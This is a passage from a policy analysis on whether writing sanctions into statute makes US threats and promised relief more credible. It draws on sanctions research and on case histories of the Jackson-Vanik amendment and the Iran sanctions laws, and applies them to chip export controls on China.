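| Statute that makes Washington less likely to give up | 10% | 10% | 5 years | 50% |
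| Statute that also makes China doubt the promise of relief | 3% | 10% | 7.7 years | 23% |

The statute that spoils the promise lasts longest and achieves least. Anyone who looked only at duration would rank it first.

Sanctions can end when the target complies or when the sender capitulates. Attia, Grauvogel and von Soest (2020), in *The termination of international sanctions*, studied these two endings with a competing-risks model, which estimates the chance of each while the other remains possible. Targets were significantly more likely to comply when their economies were weak and their politics volatile. Senders were more likely to capitulate when they were politically aligned with the target and when their own leadership changed.

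The result on leadership bears on the case for codification. If chip controls still rest on agency rules when a new American president takes office in 2029, that would be a likely moment for Washington to drop them without getting anything in return, and a statute would make this harder. But McGillivray and Stam (2004), in *Political Institutions, Coercive Diplomacy, and the Duration of Economic Sanctions*, applied a duration model to 47 sanctions events with 272 observations and found that leadership change strongly affected how long sanctions lasted in non-democracies but had no relation to it in democracies. Both findings could hold if a new democratic leader is more likely to abandon old sanctions and the target is less likely to concede while it waits to see what the leader does. These effects would offset each other in a study that counts all endings together. A sample of 47 events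 could also miss a moderate effect.

Krustev and Morgan (2011), in *Ending Economic Coercion*, argue that bargaining between governments explains short sanctions episodes but cannot easily explain long ones, because two governments that were simply bargaining would have settled. As sanctions continue, bargaining seems to matter less and shifts in domestic politics more. A chip law might therefore start as leverage over Beijing, but ten years later its survival could depend on who holds power in Washington.

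Mo, whose earlier bargaining model gave the negotiator an interest of her own, studied sanctions with Han Dorussen in 2001. In their model, governments commit themselves to a position by relying on domestic groups with a stake in the disputed policy. This strengthens a government's bargaining position but makes the dispute harder to resolve. Using data on sanctions begun between 1914 and 1990, they found that such strategies affected how long the sanctions lasted. Their study comes closer than most work to testing Schelling's logic, though a domestic lobby constrains a government less than a statute does.

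The best statistical evidence on sanctions relief comes from research on how sanctions are designed. *International Sanctions Termination, 1990–2018* (Attia and Grauvogel 2023) covers 399 cases involving the European Union, the United Nations, the United States and regional bodies, coded from official documents instead of the press reports used in earlier datasets. Senders had lifted more than 73% of these sanctions by 2018. Sanctions were shorter when the requirements for ending them were clearly stated, and significantly longer when the sender changed its goals along the way or invested in monitoring.

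A clear exit clause may bring compliance, since a target that knows what it must do to get sanctions lifted can decide whether to do it. A target has less reason to try if the demands keep changing. But governments probably also write clear requirements when they want something small and definite, and pay for monitors when they expect a long dispute, so the results may partly reflect selection effects.

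Recording only the date sanctions end also misses partial relief. Grauvogel and Attia (2020), in *How Do International Sanctions End?*, criticise treating the end of sanctions as a single event, because governments sometimes ease restrictions and then tighten them again. A dataset built that way would record US chip controls as continuous since 2022 and omit the new licensing rule for the H200 in January 2026. Elshehawy, Marinov and colleagues (2023), in *SASCAT*, similarly warn that datasets drawn from secondary sources can leave out how governments threaten, impose and remove sanctions, so they used government documents and text-analysis software.

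### Congress against the president

Presidents often object to sanctions bills. In *Forcing the President's Hand* (2020), Tama shows that legislators overcome this opposition surprisingly often, and that presidents sign and carry out sanctions laws they consider unwise. One reason he gives elsewhere is that the bills are relatively easy to pass. They usually need no new spending, they appeal to both parties, and they let members show voters that they are doing something. A president who vetoes one looks soft and loses political capital.

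Tama also argues that a sanctions bill can change policy without becoming law. The TIES coders partly agree, since they count drafting legislation against a country as a threat. A bill in committee has an advantage over a statute, because a president can point to it in negotiations and ask congressional leaders to hold it back if the other side concedes. In May 2025 a bill threatening new penalties on Russia had 79 co-sponsors in the Senate, more than enough to override a veto. The AI OVERWATCH Act could serve a president in the same way, though the White House has so far treated it more as a threat to itself.

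Tama (2025) reports in *How Congress Can Shape America's Use of Economic Sanctions* that most sanctions laws with a waiver nevertheless led the executive branch to impose the sanctions. This fits poorly with the simplest bargaining model, in which an unlimited waiver cancels the effect of Congress. He argues that having to issue a waiver forces officials to consider whether to impose the sanctions and gives supporters of sanctions a chance to lobby them. Some of these presidents may have agreed with Congress, however, and their cases would not show whether a waiver cancels its influence.

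Tama thinks that many sanctions laws give their targets too little reason to comply and often last indefinitely without changing anything. He recommends certification clauses and sunsets, which is consistent with the finding that clear termination requirements shorten sanctions. He also defends disapproval votes on lifting sanctions, which make relief less certain for a target that has complied.

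### Whether legislatures make promises last

Research on international agreements bears more directly on promises. In *Democratic Commitments* (2000), the political scientist Lisa Martin proposed that when a legislature has a regular, institutional role in foreign policy, other states find the country's commitments more credible and cooperate with it more. Lawmakers who help make a deal are less likely to obstruct it later, and their objections come out before anyone signs. She tested her argument partly with a regression analysis of how presidents choose between treaties and executive agreements. She found little sign that presidents used executive agreements to evade Congress, which kept several ways to influence both.

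An American president can conclude an agreement in several ways. A treaty under Article II of the Constitution needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. A congressional-executive agreement needs a majority in both chambers, and Congress can approve it before the talks, through a general law, or after seeing the result. A sole executive agreement rests on the president's own powers. Martin (2003) argued in *The President and International Commitments* that a president who chooses the slow and difficult treaty route signals that he intends to comply.

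In 2019, Julian Nyarko tested whether treaties last longer than executive agreements by recording when US agreements concluded between 1982 and 2012 dropped off the State Department's list of treaties in force. Treaties lasted significantly longer, even after he controlled for the president, the subject, the partner country and divided government. Cohen (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Julian Nyarko, “Giving the Treaty a Purpose”*, notes that Nyarko's data could not cleanly separate the agreements that Congress had approved from those that presidents made alone. Yet agreements that Congress approved after negotiation may have lasted about as long as treaties, while those resting on earlier general laws expired sooner. If so, a vote on the actual deal could matter more than the Senate's two-thirds threshold.

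Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objected that Nyarko had ignored how long the parties meant their agreements to last. Her random sample of 234 agreements from around the world includes 76 with the United States. Among those 76, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have a fixed term and to deal with matters whose future was hard to predict. For instance, the United States and Taiwan signed four food-aid agreements between 1957 and 1967, changing the commodities and quantities each time. Nyarko's method would count each expiry as a failure, although the cooperation continued.

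Her other example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. They could agree only because the deal was temporary, and the members revised the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. By 1983 Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2% to 30.8%. Chip quotas pose the same difficulty, since neither government knows how good Chinese chips will be in five years. A two-year agreement that both sides expect to renegotiate might be easier to believe than a permanent one.

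Koremenos adds that an agreement may be permanent because it requires little of its members. She cites the convention on racial discrimination, which is still in force but required less change from the United States than the coffee quotas did.

Swaine (2019), in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, noted that the State Department's list does not explain why an agreement disappeared from it. The agreement may have expired, been replaced or ended because the other country withdrew. The list also keeps agreements that everyone ignores. Swaine doubted that foreign governments pay much attention to an agreement's legal form. Writers usually cite three cases in which another state supposedly insisted on a treaty. In two of them, both arms agreements with Moscow, US senators demanded the treaty form. Only the Philippines, in talks over American bases, wanted US Senate approval.

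This counts somewhat against the prediction that governments will ask for legislation before they trust sanctions relief. But Swaine mostly compared treaties with agreements that Congress had also approved, and in one of the arms cases Russia refused an American offer of non-binding pledges. Governments may care a good deal about whether a promise is binding but very little about which American procedure made it binding.

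Some lawyers think statutes make stronger international commitments than treaties do. Opinio Juris' *Creating Strong International Commitments* (2008) points out that a congressional-executive agreement is itself federal legislation, while many treaties need a further law to take effect domestically. Swaine describes a related argument by the law professor Oona Hathaway that it is easier for a president to withdraw unilaterally from a treaty than from a congressional-executive agreement. Neither form would by itself stop a president from reimposing chip controls by agency rule.

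### How voters react to a retreat

Fearon's theory of audience costs depends on voters punishing a leader who backs down from a threat. Michael Tomz tested this in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007) with a survey of more than a thousand American adults. Respondents read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version the president stayed out from the start, and in the other he threatened to push the invaders back and then did nothing. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat, and many respondents explained that backing down damaged their country's reputation.

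Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard replied in *The Cost of Empty Threats: A Penny, Not a Pound* (2011), which looked at real crises. They argued that leaders avoid explicit threats because they want room to manoeuvre, and that the public cares more about the policy than about whether the president was consistent. They also doubted that authoritarian governments notice the political cost to democratic leaders of backing down. Respondents in a survey experiment are told about the broken threat, but in ordinary life they might never hear of it.

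Later experiments confirmed the effect but found it smaller. Graeme Davies and Robert Johns found in 2013 that British voters also punish empty threats, though the penalty depends on the kind of crisis. In 2016 Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger pointed out that Tomz's respondents might have disliked the threat itself, so they added a version in which the president carried it out. They concluded that the standard design can overstate how much people mind inconsistency. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in 2012 that a president loses less support if he says that new information changed his mind. Erik Lin-Greenberg (2019) found that substituting a milder measure also softens the reaction, so a president who relaxed chip export controls could limit the backlash by announcing another restriction on China.

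These experiments mostly concern military force, which voters notice. Stephen Chaudoin (2014) instead studied broken trade agreements and found that learning of a violation mainly affected people without firm views on trade, while those with firm views barely reacted. Voters who care about chips have probably made up their minds about China, and would judge a president on the policy whether or not he had broken a promise to Beijing. None of these researchers compared voters' reactions to a president dropping an agency rule with their reactions to one waiving a statute, so the claim that voters punish a retreat more when a law is involved remains a guess.

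Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe reported similar evidence from China in 2019. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when their government had explicitly threatened force. They approved of tough but vague language even when no action followed. Xi can therefore expect some disapproval at home if he retreats from a specific threat over minerals, and little if he has kept the threat vague.

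## The Jackson-Vanik amendment, 1972 to today

The Jackson-Vanik amendment, part of the Trade Act of 1974, withheld normal trade from communist countries that stopped their citizens from emigrating. Historians can get closer than the statistics do to why a target gave way or refused, because the negotiators' letters, Soviet diplomatic reports and the transcript of a Politburo meeting are public, and demographers have counted the emigrants year by year. The law is also a long test of whether promised relief arrives, because Congress still applies it to countries that the president found compliant in 1997.

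### The trade agreement and the exit tax

In 1951 the United States withdrew "most-favoured-nation" treatment from the Soviet Union and nearly every other communist country. The term means the ordinary tariffs that the United States charges most trading partners, and US law has called it "normal trade relations" since 1998. In October 1972 the Nixon administration signed a trade agreement to restore this treatment to the Soviet Union, but the tariffs could not change until Congress passed a law.

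Two months earlier, Soviet officials had begun charging people who wanted to emigrate to non-socialist countries for the cost of their education. The fee could reach the equivalent of several tens of thousands of dollars, according to Pregelj (2005), in *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment*, and it fell mainly on Jews who wanted to move to Israel or the United States. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded with a bill that made normal tariffs conditional on free emigration. They introduced it with many co-sponsors in early October, days before the two governments signed the trade agreement. The negotiators therefore signed knowing that Congress might not carry out their deal. Bargaining models predict that an agreement's terms will reflect opposition this visible, but the terms of this agreement did not.

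Moscow soon stopped collecting the tax. Pregelj dates the change to late 1972, while Henry Kissinger, who became secretary of state in 1973, dated it to that year. At a Politburo meeting on 20 March 1973, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained that officials were still collecting the tax and linked this to the campaign for Jackson's amendment. The amendment therefore probably ended collection of the tax before either chamber had passed it. Moscow gave up fairly little revenue. The Forward reported that a 1973 KGB study found that only 13% of the first wave of emigrants had a college education, so most of them would have owed little or nothing.

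### Kissinger between Jackson and Moscow

In December 1973 the House passed the trade bill with the emigration condition and without a waiver. Kissinger thought private assurances from Moscow would achieve more than a law. But he needed the trade bill, and according to the State Department's historians, he had to bargain with Jackson to get it.

On 18 October 1974 Kissinger and Senator Henry M. Jackson exchanged letters, which Jackson's office released as *Letters of Agreement on Trade and Emigration Amendment for Signature* (1974). Kissinger wrote that the administration had received assurances that the Soviet authorities would not punish people for applying to leave, would handle applications in order of receipt, and would keep the exit tax suspended. He assumed that emigration would then rise above its 1973 level. In return, Jackson agreed to let the president waive the restriction. In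 his reply he set a minimum of 60,000 visas a year, about 70% more than the record number of Jews who had left in 1973.

No Soviet official had promised that number. Three days later the White House said that Kissinger's letter contained every assurance it had received (Sonnenfeldt 1974, *Message From the Counselor of the Department of State*), but Jackson went on citing 60,000. He had never discussed the terms with Moscow, and told reporters that "we purposely avoided negotiating with the Russians", according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *First Effects on USSR Emigration Not Expected to Be Felt*. Only Kissinger knew what both sides thought they had agreed to, and he had reasons to let each of them go on thinking it.

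Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko objected almost at once. In a letter he gave Kissinger on 26 October, he wrote that the exchange had created a "distorted impression", that his government had given no assurances, and that it expected the United States to lift its trade restrictions unconditionally (summarised in JTA's *Gromyko Repudiates Letter of Understanding Between Kissinger and Jackson on Soviet Emigration*). Kissinger did not tell Congress about the letter. The Soviet news agency TASS published it on 18 December, while Kissinger was having breakfast with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. According to Dobrynin's *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger* (1975), an aide ran in with the text, and Kissinger complained angrily that Moscow should have warned him.

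Congress passed the Trade Act two days later, and President Gerald Ford signed it on 3 January 1975. On 14 January the US government announced that the Soviet Union would not accept trade on the new law's terms, which ended the 1972 agreement.

### What the law offered

The amendment covers "nonmarket economy" countries, which in practice meant communist ones. A country cannot receive normal tariffs, US government credits or a trade agreement if it does any of the following:

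- denies its citizens the right or opportunity to emigrate
- charges more than a nominal tax on emigration or on the documents it requires
- charges a citizen more than a nominal sum for wanting to leave.

The president can restore the benefits by reporting every six months that the country is not violating these conditions. He can also waive the conditions if he tells Congress that the waiver will substantially promote free emigration and that he has received assurances about the country's future conduct. Waivers expire each July unless he renews them. Congress can vote to block a renewal, but this procedure does not apply to a country's first waiver. To receive normal tariffs, a country also needs a bilateral trade agreement, which Congress must approve.

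Another new law reduced what Moscow could gain by complying. Senator Adlai Stevenson III had added to it a $300 million limit on new loans to the Soviet Union from the Export-Import Bank, the government agency that lends to foreign buyers of American goods. The president could exceed the limit only if Congress voted to approve. The Soviet Union exported mostly raw materials, on which normal tariffs would have saved it little, but it wanted large loans to develop Siberian oil and gas. Many later accounts blame the Stevenson limit at least as much as Jackson-Vanik for the Soviet rejection.

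By January 1975 the offer was much worse than the one Brezhnev had accepted in 1972. Moscow would have to give public assurances about its domestic policy in return for very little credit and 18 months of normal tariffs, with renewal uncertain every year after that. In the relief calculation, Congress had made the concession harder for Moscow to make and reduced both the value of the relief and the probability that it would last.

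### Did the law get people out?

Tolts (2021), in *A Half Century of Jewish Emigration from the Former Soviet Union*, gives yearly figures for Jews and their relatives by destination. Added together, they come to these totals:

| Year | Emigrants (thousands) | Year | Emigrants (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1.0 | 1981 | 9.5 |
| 1971 | 13.1 | 1982 | 2.7 |
| 1972 | 31.7 | 1983 | 1.3 |
| 1973 | 34.8 | 1984 | 0.9 |
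| 1974 | 20.6 | 1985 | 1.2 |
| 1975 | 13.2 | 1986 | 0.9 |
| 1976 | 14.3 | 1987 | 8.2 |
| 1977 | 16.8 | 1988 | 19.0 |
| 1978 | 28.9 | 1989 | 69.5 |
| 1979 | 51.4 | 1990 | 200.2 |
| 1980 | 21.5 | 1991 | 191.0 |

Critics of the law point out that emigration rose before Jackson introduced it and fell by more than 60% between 1973 and 1975, as it moved through Congress and became law. Kissinger argued for the rest of his life that quiet diplomacy had been working and that Jackson had spoiled it by demanding a public surrender. But part of the fall was unrelated to US policy. After the October 1973 war, fewer Soviet Jews wanted to move to Israel, and the number who went there halved in 1974.

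The law's defenders reply that quiet diplomacy worked because Jackson's bill gave Kissinger something to warn Moscow about. The physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov urged Congress in 1973 to pass the amendment, and some Jewish activists in Moscow stayed calm when the trade deal collapsed. One of them, Alexander Lerner, predicted that emigration would continue, according to Jewish Observer's *Soviet rejection of the Trade Bill* (1975). Emigration did continue, at about two-thirds of the previous year's level. Supporters also credit the law with the release of tens of thousands of Jews in the late 1970s. JTA's *Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration Linked to U.S.-Soviet Relations* presents this claim alongside the yearly numbers.

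The law's terms barely changed, so they cannot by themselves explain why 900 people left in one year and 51,400 in another. Moscow's hope of a waiver, however, could have varied. In 1978 and 1979 the two governments were finishing the SALT II treaty on nuclear arms, and the Carter administration was discussing waivers for both the Soviet Union and China. The treaty and the possible waiver each gave Soviet leaders a reason to please Washington, so the surge in emigration fits the détente explanation and the Jackson-Vanik explanation equally well.

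The decline that followed is a little more informative. According to JTA's *Report on Soviet Jewish Emigration*, researchers at the National Conference on Soviet Jewry concluded that Soviet leaders had decided to cut emigration in the summer of 1979. That was before the invasion of Afghanistan in December and the breakdown in relations that people often blame for the decline. SALT II was running into trouble in the Senate that summer, and Jackson was one of its main opponents. In October Carter gave a waiver to China but not to the Soviet Union, although Soviet emigration that year reached 86% of Jackson's benchmark. If Soviet leaders had been allowing emigration in the hope of relief, they had good reason to conclude that it was not coming.

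Grain sales explain less of the change in Soviet emigration. The law did not stop American companies from selling grain for cash, and emigration hardly changed after the Soviet Union signed a long-term agreement to buy it in October 1975. Emigration fell during Carter's partial grain embargo of 1980 and 1981, but it kept falling after Ronald Reagan lifted the embargo, and a further grain agreement in 1983 did not revive it. Credits might have mattered more, but the Stevenson limit left the United States with few to offer, so nobody can say how larger credits would have affected emigration.

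Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms account for the largest emigration numbers. Emigration rose from under 1,000 in 1986 to 200,000 in 1990, while the Soviet Union still lacked normal US tariff rates. Tolts associates the peak with the crisis that preceded the country's collapse, which gave people a reason to leave just as the government let them go. Jackson-Vanik had a smaller role at the end. President George H. W. Bush signed a new trade agreement with Gorbachev in June 1990 but said he would not send it to Congress until the Soviet legislature had written free emigration into law. The legislature passed that law in May 1991, so Bush did get a foreign government to codify a promise, although he had already granted some relief through a waiver in December 1990.

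The threat was therefore most useful between October 1972 and December 1974, when Congress had not yet settled the terms, Moscow could still hope for unconditional relief, and Kissinger could point to Jackson without being bound by him. Enactment fixed the terms publicly and left only the prospect of a waiver as leverage. No president offered the Soviet Union a waiver for almost 16 years. A president could have issued a first one at any time, but he needed Soviet assurances to justify it and would have had to defend it to Jackson's supporters.

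### Romania and Hungary

Romania accepted the terms that Moscow refused, and received its first waiver in April 1975. By 1984, members of Congress had introduced 11 resolutions to block its renewal, all unsuccessful. The yearly review still gave Washington some leverage. In 1982 Romania introduced an education tax on emigrants much like the Soviet one. Reagan announced in March 1983 that he would end Romania's normal tariffs. After the Romanian government promised not to collect the tax, he renewed the waiver. This is probably the clearest concession obtained under the law after 1975. Romania already had normal tariffs and stood to lose them, so Washington did not have to persuade it to trust a promised reward.

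Romania ended the arrangement in 1988 by renouncing its most-favored-nation trade status rather than continuing to meet the conditions. By then, Romania's critics in Congress were complaining about much more than emigration.

Hungary's case was less contested. It received a waiver in 1978, faced one failed disapproval resolution, in 1983, and was found compliant in October 1989. Congress made its trade status permanent in 1992.

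### China and the yearly votes

China received its waiver in October 1979. Emigration was never much of an issue. When Carter raised it with Deng Xiaoping that January, Deng is said to have asked whether the United States would like ten million Chinese. For ten years the renewals passed with almost no opposition.

After Chinese troops killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, Congress used the annual renewal of China's waiver to argue about human rights, arms sales and trade. The House voted to disapprove the waiver in 1990, 1991 and 1992, but the Senate did not. The original law let either chamber block a waiver alone, but in August 1990 Congress complied with the *Chadha* ruling by requiring a joint resolution, which the president could veto. The ruling probably saved China's trade status, though some representatives may have voted for disapproval only because they expected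 the Senate or the president to stop it.

Congress also passed two bills in 1992 that set conditions on China's status, and Bush vetoed both. The Senate voted 60 to 38 to override the first veto, six votes short of two-thirds.

Bill Clinton had criticised Bush's policy, and in May 1993 he issued an executive order linking the next year's renewal of China's trade status to human rights. China would have to allow emigration, honour an agreement on prison labour, and make "overall significant progress" on matters such as political prisoners and Tibet. Sponsors in Congress set aside their own bill. American companies lobbied against the conditions, officials in Clinton's economic agencies opposed them openly, and China made few concessions. In May 1994 Clinton acknowledged that China had not made the required progress, renewed its status anyway and ended the link.

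Clinton's retreat is good evidence that a threat resting on a president's word is weak when carrying it out would hurt the president. It is weaker evidence that a statute would have worked. Beijing regarded some of the demands as threats to its rule and might have accepted higher tariffs instead of meeting them. A statute would have prevented the retreat, but the result could have been a trade war with no improvement in human rights.

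After 1992 every disapproval resolution on China failed in the House. In 1999 China agreed to open its markets as part of its bid to join the World Trade Organization (WTO). The following year Congress voted to make China's normal trade status permanent, effective January 2002. US tariffs on Chinese goods hardly changed, since China had paid the ordinary rates for two decades. But permanent status removed the risk that a failed renewal would raise the average tariff on those goods from about 4% to 37%.

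Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão estimated in 2017 that removing this threat explained more than a third of the growth in China's exports to the United States between 2000 and 2005. Justin Pierce and Peter Schott found in 2016 that American manufacturing jobs fell most in the industries where the threatened tariff increase had been largest. Other things changed when China joined the WTO, but both studies compare industries that had faced larger and smaller threatened increases, which helps separate the effect of the threat from those other changes. They suggest that relief which lapses every year is worth much less than permanent relief on the same terms, even when the yearly renewal has never failed. A Chinese company deciding whether to build data centres around American chips would face the same problem if its licences had to be renewed every year.

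### How long compliant countries waited

Jackson-Vanik has no clause that releases a country once it has complied. The president can certify compliance, but Congress has to pass a law to release the country permanently. The dates below come mostly from Pregelj.

| Country | Found compliant | Released by Congress | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czechoslovakia | October 1991 | April 1992 | 6 months |
| Romania | May 1995 | November 1996 | 1.5 years |
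| Kyrgyzstan | December 1997 | June 2000 | 2.5 years |
| Armenia | June 1997 | January 2005 | 7.5 years |
| Ukraine | June 1997 | 2006 | About 9 years |
| Russia | September 1994 | December 2012 | 18 years |
| Kazakhstan | December 1997 | Not yet | 29 years so far |

Waiting for repeal did little direct harm. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Reassessing Jackson-Vanik Amendment* explains that countries with conditional status pay the same tariffs as those with permanent status and rarely lose their status. This also made Congress slow to act. Few American companies gained much from repeal, and members could use the law to raise other complaints about Russia. William Pomeranz of the Kennan Institute, a Washington research centre on Russia, called the law "a bit of a political football" in the Wilson Center's *Jackson-Vanik in Today's World*.

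Russia's entry to the WTO in August 2012 gave Congress a reason to act. WTO members must give one another normal tariffs unconditionally, and a member that refuses can lose the benefit of the newcomer's concessions. American exporters would have been at a disadvantage in Russia, so they wanted the amendment lifted. Congress released Russia and Moldova from it that December, two decades after the emigration problem had been solved, by 365 votes to 43 in the House and 92 to 4 in the Senate. The same act, known as the Magnitsky Act, imposed sanctions on Russian officials whom the United States held responsible for the death in prison of Sergei Magnitsky, a tax adviser who had accused officials of fraud. Russia retaliated by banning Americans from adopting Russian children. Congress suspended Russia's normal trade status in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine.

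In 2026 the amendment still covers eight countries. Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan have temporary normal trade status, while Belarus, Cuba and North Korea have none. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment and Permanent Normal Trade Relations* (2023), members of Congress have introduced bills to release some of the Central Asian countries since the 2001–2002 Congress, and the earlier bills all died in committee.

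Hardly anyone defends the law as an emigration measure. Marco Rubio, now secretary of state, has called it in some cases "an absurd relic of the past", as Haidar (2026) reports in *Jackson-Vanik Repeal Gains Momentum as U.S. Courts Central Asia*. Senators and representatives from both parties introduced new repeal bills in November 2025, partly because Washington wants Central Asian minerals. A House committee considered a bill for Kazakhstan in 2026, according to Kemelova (2026), in *US Lawmaker Urges End to Cold War-Era Trade Restrictions on Kazakhstan*. The remaining argument for the law is the leverage it gives Washington on other matters. For example, in 2020 two human rights groups asked senators to press the State Department to stop certifying Tajikistan because of its wider human rights record.

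### What the law won and what it cost

Whether presidents kept enforcing the amendment depended on the country. They kept the restriction on the Soviet Union until December 1990, even when they badly wanted better relations, but they renewed China's waiver every year regardless of what Beijing did. The clause barely constrained them on China because more Americans would have lost money if they had enforced it there. China's importance as a market makes its case the more worrying precedent for chip controls with a waiver.

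The amendment won limited concessions. The bill helped to end the Soviet exit tax, and the yearly review stopped a Romanian one. The amendment may have contributed to the surge in Soviet emigration in the late 1970s, but the much larger exodus after 1986 would very probably have happened without it.

Without that flexibility, the United States lost the 1972 trade agreement and most of a debt settlement. Moscow had agreed to repay $722 million for wartime Lend-Lease supplies, but most of the payments depended on normal tariffs, and it stopped paying after the first $48 million. The later harm, from what other governments learned, is harder to measure. In October 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, compared a new US sanctions law with Jackson-Vanik and predicted that it too would outlive more than one generation of politicians, according to RIA Novosti's *Медведев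 сравнил законы Грэма и Джексона-Вэника* (2026). He has an interest in telling Russians that concessions would gain them nothing, but after an 18-year wait they have some reason to believe him.

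## Codified Iran sanctions, 1996 to 2026

Jackson-Vanik withheld US trade, but Congress had little trade left to withhold from Iran because President Clinton had banned nearly all of it by executive order in 1995. Congress instead passed laws penalising foreign companies and banks that did business with Iran. These penalties, known as secondary sanctions, work only if a firm in France or South Korea believes the United States will punish it. A US law to stop data centres in other countries from renting compute to Chinese firms would rely on the same kind of threat.

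### A law that presidents declined to use

The Iran Sanctions Act of 1996 required the president to impose at least two of six listed penalties on any foreign company that invested more than $40 million a year in Iran's oil and gas industry. He could waive them in the national interest. The European Union objected that Congress was trying to regulate European companies and threatened to bring a case at the WTO. In May 1998 the Clinton administration found that Total of France, Gazprom of Russia and Petronas of Malaysia had broken the law with a $2 billion investment in an Iranian gas field, and it waived the penalties the same day.

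No president penalised a company under the act until September 2010, when the State Department sanctioned an Iranian state-owned trading firm in Switzerland. Presidents had usually avoided the embarrassment of issuing a waiver by never finishing an investigation. For 14 years the act's mandatory wording, "shall", did little to constrain them, though the law may still have deterred some investors.

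Congress responded by writing tighter laws:

| Law | What it required | How the president could hold back | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Sanctions Act, 1996 | Penalties on foreign investors in Iranian oil and gas | A waiver, or an unfinished investigation | No penalties until 2010 |
| Comprehensive Iran Sanctions, Accountability, and Divestment Act, 2010 | Penalties on sellers of petrol to Iran; loss of US accounts for foreign banks that dealt with blacklisted Iranian banks | A waiver, or an exemption for companies that promised to leave Iran | Five large oil companies promised to leave; two foreign banks lost access in 2012 |
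| Section 1245 of the 2012 defence act | Loss of US accounts for banks that dealt with Iran's central bank, including over oil | An exception for countries that significantly cut their oil purchases, or a waiver | 20 governments received exceptions |
| Iran Threat Reduction and Syria Human Rights Act, 2012 | Payments for Iranian oil had to stay in the buying country | The same exceptions and waivers | Iran lost the use of most of its hard currency abroad |
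| Iran Freedom and Counter-Proliferation Act, 2013 | Penalties on dealings with Iran's energy, shipping and shipbuilding industries | A waiver | Its main provisions took effect in July 2013 |

### Section 1245 and Iranian oil

In late 2011 Senators Robert Menendez and Mark Kirk proposed the measure that became section 1245 of the defence act. Iran's central bank received the payments for the country's oil, and under the measure foreign banks that handled those payments would lose their accounts in the United States and most of their ability to deal in dollars. Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner wrote to the Senate to oppose the plan, and Wendy Sherman, a senior State Department official, warned senators that it could raise oil prices and leave Iran with more money. The Senate adopted the amendment by 100 votes to 0 on 1 December, and President Barack Obama signed the act on 31 December.

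The exception for countries that cut their purchases made the threat much easier to carry out. No administration would willingly have cut China's or Japan's largest banks off from the dollar. Under section 1245 it only had to ask each government to buy significantly less Iranian oil, and then ask again every 180 days. By the end of June 2012 all the main buyers, including China and India, had received exceptions. US diplomats could tell them that Congress had left the administration no choice, which is close to what Schelling saw in the aid talks of his time. This statute is probably the best example of Congress making a president issue a threat he would not have made alone.

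Iranian oil exports changed as follows. The figures are estimates, and those after 2018 are rougher because Iran hid many of its shipments.

| Date | Exports (million barrels a day) | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 2.5 | Nothing yet |
| July 2012 | 1.2 | Section 1245 and the EU embargo were in force |
| Late 2013 | 1.0 | Buyers had kept cutting |
| January 2015 | 1.1 | The interim nuclear deal had stopped further cuts |
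| Early 2018 | 2.5 | Obama had waived the statutes in 2016 |
| Late 2019 | Under 0.5 | Trump had ended the waivers and the exceptions |
| 2024 | About 1.5 | The laws were the same, but China was buying |

The EU, whose members had been buying about 20% of Iran's oil exports, decided on its own embargo on 23 January 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2012). Those purchases came to roughly 0.5 million barrels a day, a third of the 1.5 million by which Iran's exports had fallen by late 2013. Other buyers, mostly in Asia, accounted for the remaining million.

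Section 1245 does not account for all of that million. The EU also barred European insurers, which covered most of the world's fleet, from covering tankers carrying Iranian oil. Japan's government had to insure its own tankers, and South Korea stopped importing Iranian oil for about two months. European governments had their own reasons to act, including an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report on possible Iranian weapons research. But some European refiners would have cut their purchases even without an EU embargo, because section 1245 threatened their banks too. A fair guess is that the statute caused between a third and two-thirds of the fall.

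### Did the statutes produce the 2013 deal?

In November 2013 Iran and six powers signed an interim agreement, the Joint Plan of Action. Iran froze much of its nuclear programme and gave up its most highly enriched uranium in exchange for about $7 billion in sanctions relief.

Kenneth Katzman, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, updated the same report for Congress throughout this period, so successive editions show what officials believed before the outcome was known. On 2 December 2011, the day after the Senate vote, Katzman (2011) wrote in *Iran Sanctions* that many officials seemed to agree that sanctions had not yet hurt Iran enough to change its policy. In July 2012 he reported that US officials thought the oil sanctions had brought Iran back to the table with more serious intentions. In January 2013 he described key Iranian leaders as considering the need for a compromise.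 Two years later he wrote only that sanctions "arguably contributed" to the interim deal.

Inflation passed 50%, the currency collapsed, and the economy shrank by about 5% in 2013. That June, Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had campaigned on ending the country's isolation. American and Iranian officials had already met secretly in Oman in July 2012 and March 2013, with the consent of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, so the election cannot fully explain Iran's willingness to negotiate.

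Critics of the leverage claim point to what Washington gave up. Earlier administrations had demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether. In the Oman talks the Obama administration indicated that it could accept a limited programme, and Trita Parsi, who wrote a history of the negotiations, argues that this concession mattered more than the sanctions. Section 1245 had not stopped the programme, and Iran was building its own leverage while the oil sanctions tightened. It had about 8,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in late 2011 and about 19,000 two years later.

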